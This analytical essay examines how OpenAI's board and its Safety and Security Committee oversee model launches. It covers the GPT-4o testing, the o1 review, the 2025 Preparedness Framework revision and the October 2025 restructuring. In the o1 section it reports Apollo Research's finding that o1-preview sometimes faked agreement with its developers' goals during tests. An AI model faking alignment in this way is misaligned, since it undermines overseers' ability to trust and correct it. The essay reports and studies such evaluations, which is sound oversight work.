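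Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV (2024), he told the senators that OpenAI applied rigorous safety protocols "at every stage of our process" and that employees had ways to raise concerns. He also repeated a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research. On oversight, he pointed to the Safety and Security Committee, which was then reviewing OpenAI's processes. The committee was formed after GPT-4o's release, so its work could not show that any board member had examined the launch.

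On 8 August, the day OpenAI published the system card, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman another letter. They asked about whistleblower protections and conflicts of interest, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). CapEdge noted that they also asked for more detail about OpenAI's new "Integrity Line" for employees with concerns.

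### Did the process fail?

The people who told the Post that the process had failed had good reason to worry about the order of events. Leaders chose a launch date and the company planned a party before the Preparedness team tested the model. Anyone who found a serious problem that week would have had to raise it while the whole company expected the launch to go ahead. The SAG had less time than it should have, and the researchers reportedly could not check their own work. If the Journal was right about persuasion, at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

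Departing staff described similar pressure more generally. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February, said he had noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Neither man was on the Preparedness team, and Saunders had left before the GPT-4o tests, so their comments show that the complaint was common but add little about this launch.

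In OpenAI's defense, the team finished its tests, and the model passed by a wide margin, as employees had expected. GPT-4o performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and its main advances were in speed, cost, vision and audio, so there was little reason to expect a leap in its ability to build weapons or escape control. A company can reasonably spend less time testing such a model than one far more capable than any before it. The fallback plan is also evidence that managers took the possibility of a bad result seriously, since it gave them a way to respond without canceling the event.

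OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-4o with a process that would have been unsafe for a more dangerous model. Under the framework's limits, the board had no reason to block the release. But the directors could reverse any decision by Leadership, including the decision to fix a launch date before the tests had begun. Two more weeks of testing would have had little downside for OpenAI except losing the chance to get ahead of Google.

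## The Safety and Security Committee and its power to delay releases

On 21 May 2024, eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices for an AI summit in Seoul. The last item restated the beta framework's decision process, in which the board oversees Leadership (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also acknowledged that it would need more time for safety testing before major launches, and promised further details within weeks. The board formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May.

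### The advisory committee of May 2024

At first the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards. The full board would then consider its proposals, and OpenAI would publish an account of those it adopted. OpenAI had recently begun training its next frontier model, so the committee had a chance to get the rules changed before that model was ready.

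Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors: D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, who had regained his board seat in March. The other five members were employees: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Mądry, who still ran Preparedness; Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems; John Schulman, the head of alignment science; and Matt Knight, the head of security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, and several would be reviewing procedures they ran themselves. OpenAI said it would also consult outside experts, including the former officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

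Taylor chaired the committee, which reviewed company procedures and advised directors. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI had disbanded earlier that month, had done technical research. Some coverage nevertheless treated the committee as its replacement, and Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead a new team with the same charge.

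Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee in June. On 8 August OpenAI (2024) announced that it had appointed Zico Kolter to both. Kolter is a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety and robustness of machine-learning systems. He could assess much of the technical evidence himself, so the committee depended less on the staff's interpretation of it.

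The employees on the committee were already leaving or changing jobs. OpenAI moved Mądry out of Preparedness in July, and Schulman left for Anthropic in August. By April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki still held the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and its politics.

### The new role announced in September

The 90 days ended on 26 August. On 16 September, OpenAI published the results in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company said it was adopting the committee's recommendations. The first was to make the SSC "an independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair.

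| Date | Directors on the committee | Employees on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman | Mądry, Weng, Schulman, Knight, Pachocki |
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins | No change announced |
| 8 August 2024 | Kolter joins | No change announced |
| 16 September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None named |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins; Kolter still chair | None named |

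OpenAI's post left Altman's name off the list of members but did not mention that he had left the committee. Morris (2024) reported the change in the headline, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. When Obsolete asked about it the following April, a spokesperson declined to comment. The OpenAI Foundation announced the committee's latest member, Christiano, who had worked on AI standards for the US government.

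Under the September arrangement, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models, including what OpenAI learns by monitoring them after release, and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. The full board receives periodic briefings.

The SSC would also have to approve OpenAI's planned "integrated safety and security framework", which would define the criteria a model had to meet before launch. Under the beta framework, directors could only reverse a change to the rules after it was made. OpenAI did not explain how the planned framework would relate to the Preparedness Framework.

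In the most widely reported change, OpenAI wrote that the committee "will, along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". This wording does not make clear whether the committee could delay a release by itself or needed the full board to agree.

OpenAI gave a simpler account in February 2025, before the AI Action Summit in Paris. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that the SSC itself "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved" and does not mention the full board. This supports the view that the committee could act alone, but OpenAI linked the passage to its September post, so it was probably summarizing that announcement rather than reporting a new power. OpenAI also summarized the beta framework without mentioning the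 board's right to reverse decisions.

OpenAI set no deadline for the committee to act when it had concerns about a model. *OpenAI founds independent body*, published by heise online, mistakenly reported a 90-day limit, which was the length of the summer review.

### Delay and reversal compared

The September post did not repeal the beta framework, so the board's reversal right and the new power to delay existed side by side.

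| | Reversal right (December 2023) | Power to delay (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The board of directors | The SSC "along with the full board"; in the Paris statement, the SSC |
| When it applies | After Leadership decides, whether or not the model is already public | Before a release |
| What it covers | Any decision under the framework, including training, risk scores and safeguards | The timing of a model release |
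| What information prompts it | The monthly report, SAG cases and other documents sent automatically | Leadership's briefings on major releases, regular technical reports and contact with safety staff |
| Must OpenAI disclose its use? | Not to the public | Not to the public |

The power to delay is better suited to the period just before a launch, when intervention is least disruptive. A committee that has doubts about a model can ask for two more weeks of testing without rejecting Leadership's whole plan. But OpenAI did not promise to wait for the committee's consent, so a launch could go ahead if the members took no action, as with the reversal right.

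OpenAI also limited the promised briefings to "major" releases without defining the word. If Leadership decides which releases are major, it also decides which ones it must brief the committee about. Obsolete reported that OpenAI relied on a similar label in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and explained that it was not a frontier model.

The power to delay a release covers fewer kinds of decision than the right of reversal. The committee could not use it to stop a training run, correct a risk score or recall a model from the public. It could also only hold a model back, whereas the board could use the reversal right to release a model that Leadership wanted to withhold. But the committee can act on "safety concerns", a broader category than the catastrophic risk covered by the beta framework, so it could presumably delay a model over a less extreme danger, such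 as the misuse of synthetic voices.

A delay lasts until someone decides that the concerns have been dealt with, and OpenAI did not specify who decides. If the committee does, it could effectively cancel a model with an unsolvable problem by delaying it indefinitely. If Leadership does, the committee's power is much weaker, because the chief executive could declare the problem solved and launch the model.

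The two powers also rely on different sources of information. Under OpenAI's beta framework, the Preparedness team sends its monthly report to the directors as well as to Leadership. Under the September post, Leadership briefs the committee on major releases, so the committee hears about a model's risks from the people who want to launch it. The committee's contact with safety staff could correct a one-sided briefing if those staff feel free to contradict their managers.

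OpenAI did not commit to announcing a delay or explaining the reasons for one. Outsiders rarely know planned release dates, so they could easily mistake a delay ordered by the committee for an ordinary schedule change. Even employees may not have known that the committee had ordered a delay. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

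### How a board delegates power to a committee

A board normally acts by voting as a group, but it can also pass a resolution giving some of its powers to a committee, whose decisions then count as the board's own. Boards do this because a few directors can meet more often and learn a subject in more depth. Under the Delaware Code, a committee has whatever powers the resolution or the bylaws give it, apart from a few that the full board must keep, such as changing the bylaws. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) established the nonprofit as a Delaware corporation without stock, and these rules apply to such corporations unless their certificates provide otherwise.

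Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises a board's powers. The Safety and Security Committee of May 2024 included five employees, so it could advise the board but not act for it. The committee of September 2024 had four members, all directors, so it could act for the board if a resolution allowed it.

Delegating to a committee would make a quick decision easier. OpenAI's board had nine members in September 2024, so under Delaware's default rules at least five had to attend a meeting and at least three of those had to support a decision. On a committee of four, at least three members had to attend, and two votes could be enough.

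No public charter or board resolution shows that OpenAI's board delegated its right to reverse decisions to the Safety and Security Committee. The evidence for the committee's power to delay releases consists of OpenAI's own announcements, which do not mention reversal. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* states that the committee "provides oversight" of Leadership's decisions, which leaves unclear whether the committee can reverse them.

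The two powers overlap. An order to delay a launch by two weeks is a "revised course of action", which the board could already impose under the beta framework. If the committee can give that order alone, the board has in effect delegated a small part of its right to reverse decisions, though the public evidence suggests that the full board kept the rest.

A board that delegates a power to a committee can usually still use that power itself, replace the committee's members, or take the power back. In September 2024 five directors were not on the SSC: Altman, Taylor, Summers, Desmond-Hellmann and Simo. Unless OpenAI's own rules prevented it, those five could have outvoted the committee's four members and lifted a delay.

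### The review of o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, both trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2024) listed "board-level review processes" among its safety measures, including a review by the SSC. Four days later, in the post announcing the committee's new role, the company added that the committee had examined both the criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

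OpenAI's system card (2024) reported that the SAG had rated both new models Medium for persuasion and CBRN, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. GPT-4o had scored Low for CBRN, but the new models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. As a precaution, the SAG gave the versions with safeguards the same ratings. Both models were therefore within the framework's limit for release.

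A director who read the evidence closely would have had plenty to ask about:

- **Biology.** Outside scientists found that o1-preview could explain laboratory protocols thoroughly enough for novices. OpenAI argued that non-experts still could not create a biological threat, because they would lack hands-on laboratory skills. The CBRN rating depended heavily on that argument, since giving people with basic training the ability to create such a threat would have meant a High score.
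- **The version tested.** Most of the Preparedness results came from a near-final o1-preview, and the finished model did better on several tests. Its success rate on high-school-level hacking challenges was 43%, compared with 26.7% for the earlier version. On a set of real software problems it scored 41.4%, up from 28.4%. OpenAI kept the Low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy.
- **Outside evaluations.** METR received o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September. It could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Apollo Research found that o1-preview sometimes faked agreement with its developers' goals in tests designed to tempt it, though Apollo did not believe it could scheme in a way that caused catastrophic harm.

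METR finished testing three days before the launch, so directors who wanted its findings first would have had to decide within those three days. OpenAI did not disclose when the committee met, what documents it read, or whether any member objected. The system card attributed the risk ratings to the SAG and did not mention the committee or the board.

Even so, the o1 review is better evidence of board involvement than anything known about GPT-4o. OpenAI publicly stated that directors had considered o1's results, and a false statement would have been risky because so many employees could have contradicted it. The committee also looked at the launch criteria, so its members could question those as well as the results. But OpenAI is the only source for the review, and its description would fit either a long examination of the evidence or a short presentation that everyone accepted.

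The review was also a weak test of the power to delay. OpenAI announced that power after the launch and wrote that the SSC "will become" independent, so the committee that reviewed o1 was probably still only advisory, and Altman may have been a member. Kahn, Goldman and Hays later reported a dispute over the pace of o1's safety testing, but there is no public record of whether the directors heard about it.

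### How independent is the committee?

Heise online called the new committee "(almost) independent". All four members also sat on OpenAI's board, where they shared responsibility for the company's strategy and worked alongside Altman. A director who delayed an important launch would face the same colleagues at the next board meeting. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* compared the SSC with Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule some of Meta's content decisions. Unlike the SSC, the Oversight Board has no company directors among its members.

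The best reply is that the committee needed to be independent of management and drew its authority from its members' board seats. An outside panel cannot exercise a board's delegated powers, so it would have to rely on OpenAI's promise to obey it. OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent. By that standard, the September change was a large improvement, because six of the original nine members worked for the company and none of the four named in September did. D'Angelo had even voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Since October 2025, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) has required the for-profit's directors to consider only the mission, and not investors' returns, on safety and security issues.

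This reply is persuasive about the committee's legal position, but less persuasive about its ability to challenge Leadership in practice. OpenAI did not announce any technical staff who would work only for the committee. Kolter could evaluate the test results he received, but he and the other members depended on company employees to run the right tests and report any bad results.

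## What the April 2025 revision changed

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, shortly before releasing o3, a new reasoning model. The board kept its right to reverse Leadership's decisions. But OpenAI removed the provisions under which directors received information without asking for it, and gave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the job of reviewing decisions and demanding reports.

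OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, but said it would continue to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it, so the April 2025 revision still matters.

### The two texts compared

The beta framework's rules on who reports and who decides took up four pages. In version 2, OpenAI reduced most of them to one page, Appendix B, and put a few related promises about records and outside testing elsewhere.

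| Subject | Beta framework (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | The Preparedness team sends a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board | No monthly report; the SAG receives a report on each covered model |
| Unrequested documents | The board receives appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask" | No equivalent |
| SAG recommendations | The SAG Chair forwards each case to Leadership and shares it with the board | The SAG makes recommendations to Leadership |
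| Review of decisions | The board has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports | The SSC has these powers, in the same words |
| Reversal | The board may reverse a decision or mandate a different course | Unchanged; the power still belongs to "the Board" |
| Leadership's role | "Default decision-maker on all decisions" | Makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions" |
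| Acting without the SAG | Leadership may do so | Unchanged |
| SAG appointments | Leadership appoints the members and Chair in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints them |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations on the SAG's schedule, or when Leadership or the board asks | OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it thinks a deployment warrants them and they are available |
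| Internal records | Reports and decisions are visible to the board and staff, with redactions | OpenAI documents reports to the SAG and the SAG's reasoning; employees may request a summary |
| Changes to the framework | The SAG recommends, Leadership decides, the board may reverse | The same process, with a review at least once a year |

The 2023 framework described the board's role in decisions in two consecutive sentences, one about seeing processes, reviewing decisions and requiring reports, and the other about reversing decisions. Version 2 replaces the board with the SSC in the first sentence but not the second, which says "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The same paragraph defines "Board" as the OpenAI Board of Directors. The natural reading is that the SSC investigates and the full board reverses decisions.

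It is easy to miss this division, because the introduction to version 2 mentions only the committee's oversight.

Appendix B also leaves out the committee's power, announced in September 2024, to delay releases. If the committee can order a delay on its own, it could hold back a launch while the full board decides whether to reverse Leadership's approval. But OpenAI did not describe such a procedure or require the committee to tell the other directors when it finds a problem. The closest public commitment is the September 2024 promise of periodic briefings for the full board.

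### Fewer ways to learn of a decision

Directors can reverse a decision only if they learn of it in time. In the invented example used earlier for the beta framework, they received the Preparedness team's warning on day 1 and the SAG's recommendation on day 8, two days before the launch. Under version 2, they might receive neither document unless the committee had asked for it. They might first learn of the fragile safeguards from the system card, at the same time as the public.

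The committee's power to require reports, like a Delaware director's right to inspect company records, helps only members who know there is something to ask about. Automatic monthly reports avoided that problem. They also let directors notice when a report was missing and ask why, which they can't do when no report is due.

OpenAI also weakened its promises about records. In the beta framework, it said it would document "reports and decisions" and make them visible to the board. In version 2, it promised to document the reports sent to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning. It did not expressly promise an internal record of Leadership's reasons for rejecting the SAG's advice, which a director considering a reversal would most want to read. OpenAI did say it would publish its reasoning for major deployments, but a public explanation normally appears at launch or later. It published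 GPT-4o's individual risk scores 87 days after launch.

The practical loss may be smaller than the change in wording suggests. Version 2 did not withdraw the September 2024 commitments, under which the committee receives regular reports on current and future models and Leadership briefs it on major releases. It is also not public whether the board ever received the monthly reports. The promise of outside audits may never have had much effect. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had ignored it, and he called the new wording on outside testing "weaker but more honest".

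Still, a briefing from Leadership is a poor substitute for a monthly report that was meant to come from the testers themselves.

OpenAI did not draw attention to these changes. Version 2 has a change log with twelve items, and the one on governance describes how the SAG assesses risk and makes recommendations to Leadership but does not mention the board or the committee. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the process also ends with Leadership, which receives the SAG's guidance "for final decisions". OpenAI had stated in its 2023 announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the board would receive reports and could reverse decisions.

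Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete, though he did not mention the missing reports to the board. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed a different omission. Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team was to test versions of a model that it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. Stein-Perlman believed that OpenAI had ignored this promise as well. In version 2, OpenAI mentioned such training only as an example of what it might do if it planned to release a model's weights. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote, as quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He added that he was "overall happy" to see an update, which had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

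Adler's complaint also matters for the board, though he was not writing about it. Even a director who receives every report depends on the tests behind them, and a test that omits the most determined kind of misuse can make a model look safer than it is.

### A clearer decision and a vaguer standard

Version 2 made the reversal right easier to use in one respect. The beta framework made Leadership the default decision-maker on everything, including launches, but did not explicitly require the SAG to review every release. Under version 2, the SAG reviews each deployment the framework covers and gives Leadership a reasoned recommendation, and Leadership then makes a "go/no-go" decision. Every covered launch should therefore involve an identifiable decision that the board could reverse.

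The process begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold. If the SAG needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

For a model that reaches High, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. Leadership can approve or reject the SAG's recommendation.

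OpenAI's new wording also makes Leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", the risks that remain after safeguards are in place. Under the beta framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below after mitigation. Version 2 has no Medium level, and OpenAI can deploy a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

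Goldman and Kahn presented this as a loosening of the rules, because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above Medium. Mowshowitz called it "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but concluded that it was not a functional change, since under both versions OpenAI would respond to a High-risk model by adding safeguards until the risk was acceptable. His second point is stronger, because the beta framework's limit applied after mitigation and so never stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that would have been dangerous without protections.

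OpenAI had a good reason to abandon the old scores. It had planned to measure safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agreed. A model may refuse a dangerous request when asked directly but still answer a user who knows how to get around its safeguards, so a low score on the repeated test is weak evidence that they work. Stein-Perlman thought version 2 combined tests and safeguards more sensibly, but in the subtitle to the same post on his own site he called the framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". He objected that OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that safeguards work.

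This vagueness makes a director's job harder. Under the beta framework, a director could ask whether the final score was Medium and whether the tests supported it. Now the director has to decide whether Leadership was right to consider the remaining risk small enough, which takes more technical knowledge and more evidence. Under version 2, however, OpenAI no longer delivers evidence automatically.

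### New people behind the reports

OpenAI also reorganized the staff who produced that evidence. The newsletter Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his role as head of Preparedness weeks before version 2 appeared. He had replaced Mądry in July 2024. He had since joined a healthcare applications team and described himself as an intern. A company spokesperson said he had worked closely on the new framework.

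The spokesperson said OpenAI had divided its preparedness work among several teams and brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" (SAG). Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had led the SAG for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards a model needed.

Agarwal therefore took over in about February 2025, when the beta framework still called for Leadership to consult the board about the SAG's Chair. No public record shows whether it did. Under version 2, Leadership can choose her successors without consulting the directors, even though the Chair now matters more to them. The Chair makes any final decisions within the SAG, and the SAG's recommendation is probably the best single document for a director who wants to know whether staff objected to a launch.

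Appendix B does not mention the Preparedness team. Under the beta framework, that team wrote the monthly report and could ask the SAG to deal with a danger urgently. OpenAI could now break up the team without breaching its published decision-making rules. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had done so the previous month. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

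### The case for a specialist committee

Sending papers to every director each month is not obviously a good way to oversee AI safety. Many directors cannot judge a biology experiment or a hacking test, and when the whole board receives the same report, each member may assume someone else has read it carefully. A monthly schedule can also miss important dates, as it may have done with GPT-4o. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing models more often, and it gave this as one reason for revising the framework.

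A small committee can meet at short notice, follow a model through development and ask for the evidence it needs. Its chair, Kolter, specializes in the subject. Fortune (2025) reported that his position became more important that autumn, when regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation described the committee's remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI".

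The committee could restore automatic reporting on its own by telling Leadership to send it every Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report and SAG recommendation as soon as each was ready, along with the planned launch date. This would be better than the beta arrangement, because the documents would arrive with each decision instead of once a month. The committee's power to require reports seems broad enough for a standing request, but no public document shows that it has made one.

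The argument for a specialist committee is convincing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped the promise to send documents to the rest of the board. The committee could have studied the reports closely while the other directors still received copies. Because the reversal right still belongs to "the Board", the committee may have to persuade colleagues who have seen much less of the evidence, possibly within a day or two. Those colleagues include Altman, whose decision the board would be reviewing.

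### How much power the chief executive has

Critics of version 2 wrote more about the chief executive than about the board's reports. Under Appendix B, Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes all final decisions. Mowshowitz summed up the process as "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." "Full stop" goes too far, as he went on to concede, because the board can "technically" reverse the decision and can also fire Altman. He doubted that either power would matter in practice, since the 2023 board, which Altman had not hand-picked, had tried to fire him and failed. This is a reasonable worry, although D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, had voted to dismiss Altman.

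In a more formal critique, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions into categories, such as those that request, demand, encourage or allow an action. They concluded that OpenAI's chief executive could bypass the SAG and "unilaterally" deploy models with dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers had already done so.

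The paper correctly states that leadership can act without the SAG's participation and can reject its recommendations. This was equally true under the beta framework, where OpenAI wrote that the SAG could not "filibuster". Because the paper covers only version 2, it cannot show which of the chief executive's powers were new.

The claim about dangerous models is only partly right. OpenAI wrote that models with High capability "must have" adequate safeguards before deployment, so a chief executive who released one without them would be breaking the company's policy. But Leadership makes the final judgment about whether the safeguards are adequate. A chief executive could therefore accept a risk that the SAG considered too high without breaking the policy, and the release would go ahead unless the board intervened.

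OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It could do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to show that they were stronger. Coggins and colleagues quoted these conditions in a note, but their summary makes the exception sound broader than it is. The public acknowledgment could help directors who had missed the decision, if it came before the launch.

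The paper also argues that OpenAI requests accountability to the SSC without demanding it. This fits the committee's option to review decisions, since nobody has to conduct a review and the board "may" reverse a decision but need not. It fits the committee's access to information less well, because OpenAI wrote that the committee "will be given visibility" and can "require" reports, which implies that Leadership has to supply them. Outsiders have no obvious way to enforce this, and the paper is right that a voluntary policy guarantees little by itself.

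The paper was out of date in describing Altman as a co-leader of the SSC, which would mean that he helped to oversee his own decisions. Its source was OpenAI's May 2024 post announcing the original committee. OpenAI had left him off its list of members in September 2024, a year before the paper appeared. But he remained on the full board, so the concern about independence still applies to the body that can reverse his decisions.

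Mowshowitz also wrote that Leadership could revise the framework however it wanted, which is correct except that the board can reverse a revision. Under Appendix B, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides without needing the board's approval in advance. In September 2024, OpenAI had said that the SSC would approve a planned "integrated" safety framework, but Version 2 does not require the SSC to approve later amendments.

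Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI's behavior more than the framework's wording. He advised readers to think of OpenAI as "doing whatever leadership wants", and did not expect the SAG, the SSC or the board to object successfully. Appendix B can't be used to test that prediction, because directors might not use a right even if it is clearly written. The SSC's review of o1 suggests that directors looked at some safety results, but it does not show what they would do if they disagreed with Altman.

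### GPT-4.1 and the choice of models to review

All of these powers depend on an earlier decision about which models the framework covers. On 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that did especially well on programming tests, without a system card. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

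The beta framework was still in force that day, but version 2 shows how the same label could keep a later model away from the directors. OpenAI applies version 2 to a new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report. Its examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
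- any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as a release of its weights;
- a smaller update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

If staff conclude that a model is none of these and could not plausibly reach a threshold, they do not have to prepare a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG then makes no recommendation, and Leadership has no go/no-go decision to make under the framework. A committee member who asked for every SAG recommendation would therefore receive none about that model.

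When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. This is a useful check, but it works only if someone recognizes that the case is unclear and brings it to the SAG. OpenAI does not require anyone to tell the SSC about models it has excluded from the framework. The board could presumably reverse an exclusion, since its right is not limited to launches, but it would first have to find out about it.

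It is not public whether the SAG reviewed GPT-4.1. Amdo's statement concerned only the public system card, and OpenAI may have tested the model thoroughly without publishing the results.

There was also a sensible case for treating GPT-4.1 differently, because it was not OpenAI's most capable model and a full review of every minor release would leave the SAG less time for dangerous ones. Stein-Perlman approved of the new scope rules because they applied widely, including to some systems that OpenAI used only internally. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, disagreed about GPT-4.1, telling TechCrunch that its improved performance made a safety report more important, since more sophisticated models can pose greater risks.

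Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. OpenAI did describe deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, as a frontier model in its system card, but it published the card weeks after launching the tool, according to Obsolete.

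OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves less room for this kind of labeling because its scope follows definitions in Californian and European law. But OpenAI noted that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those laws' thresholds for computing power. Under version 2, the company must therefore still judge which models need an SAG recommendation, and the directors may never hear about the models it leaves out.

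## Which board holds the right after the October 2025 recapitalization

When OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the nonprofit's board governed the whole enterprise, so the meaning of "the Board" in Appendix B was clear. In the October 2025 recapitalization, the for-profit, now OpenAI Group PBC, gained its own board, while the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept its board. Eleven months later, Not For Private Gain (2026), which is critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had not revised the framework to match.

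The right to reverse safety decisions most likely stayed with the Foundation's board. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the new structure makes it less clear how that board would enforce a reversal.

### Two boards and one clause

In the introduction to version 2, OpenAI referred to "our Board's Safety and Security Committee", which suggests that "the Board" is whichever board the committee (SSC) belongs to. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both required the SSC to remain with the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is also the same corporation whose directors held the right in April 2025.

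The argument that the company's board holds the right comes from corporate law. The Framework lets "the Board" reverse decisions by the chief executive, who runs OpenAI Group PBC, and under the Delaware Code a corporation's own directors normally direct its affairs. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's directors could overrule a launch themselves. Now the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. This is a strong power, but it is a power to choose the chief executive's supervisors rather than to supervise him directly.

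The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with the nonprofit, lists six kinds of action for which the company needs the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the company's mission and selling material assets, but not releasing a model. To reverse a launch, the Foundation's board could instead act through the SSC, which has separate powers over the company, or ask the company's directors to give the order and replace any who refused. Asking would often be enough, because nearly all the directors sit on both boards.

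Which board holds the right could still decide a close vote. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the memorandum required at least one more director to sit only on that board within a year. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named one. That month Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. He did not mention a seat on the company's board, so he may be the second director.

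Suppose six directors sit on both boards and split evenly over a launch. Two more directors, who sit only on the Foundation's board, want to stop it. The Foundation's board would vote five to three to reverse the decision. The company's board would be tied, and the launch would go ahead.

Altman is on both boards, so his conflict of interest is the same whichever one holds the right. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused him and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer said Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the company and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." Not For Private Gain, however, reports that the Foundation has yet to appoint a chief executive.

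Both boards should apply the same standard at least on safety and security issues, because the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding them. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the attorneys general define these issues to include everything the SSC's members do and decide in that role. The company's directors would therefore find it hard to treat a dispute with the SSC as an ordinary business matter.

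### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general had a say because they oversee charities. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit, but changed the plan after the attorneys general intervened. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives Delaware's terms, which closely match California's and describe the SSC as a "critical decision maker" on safety and security across OpenAI.

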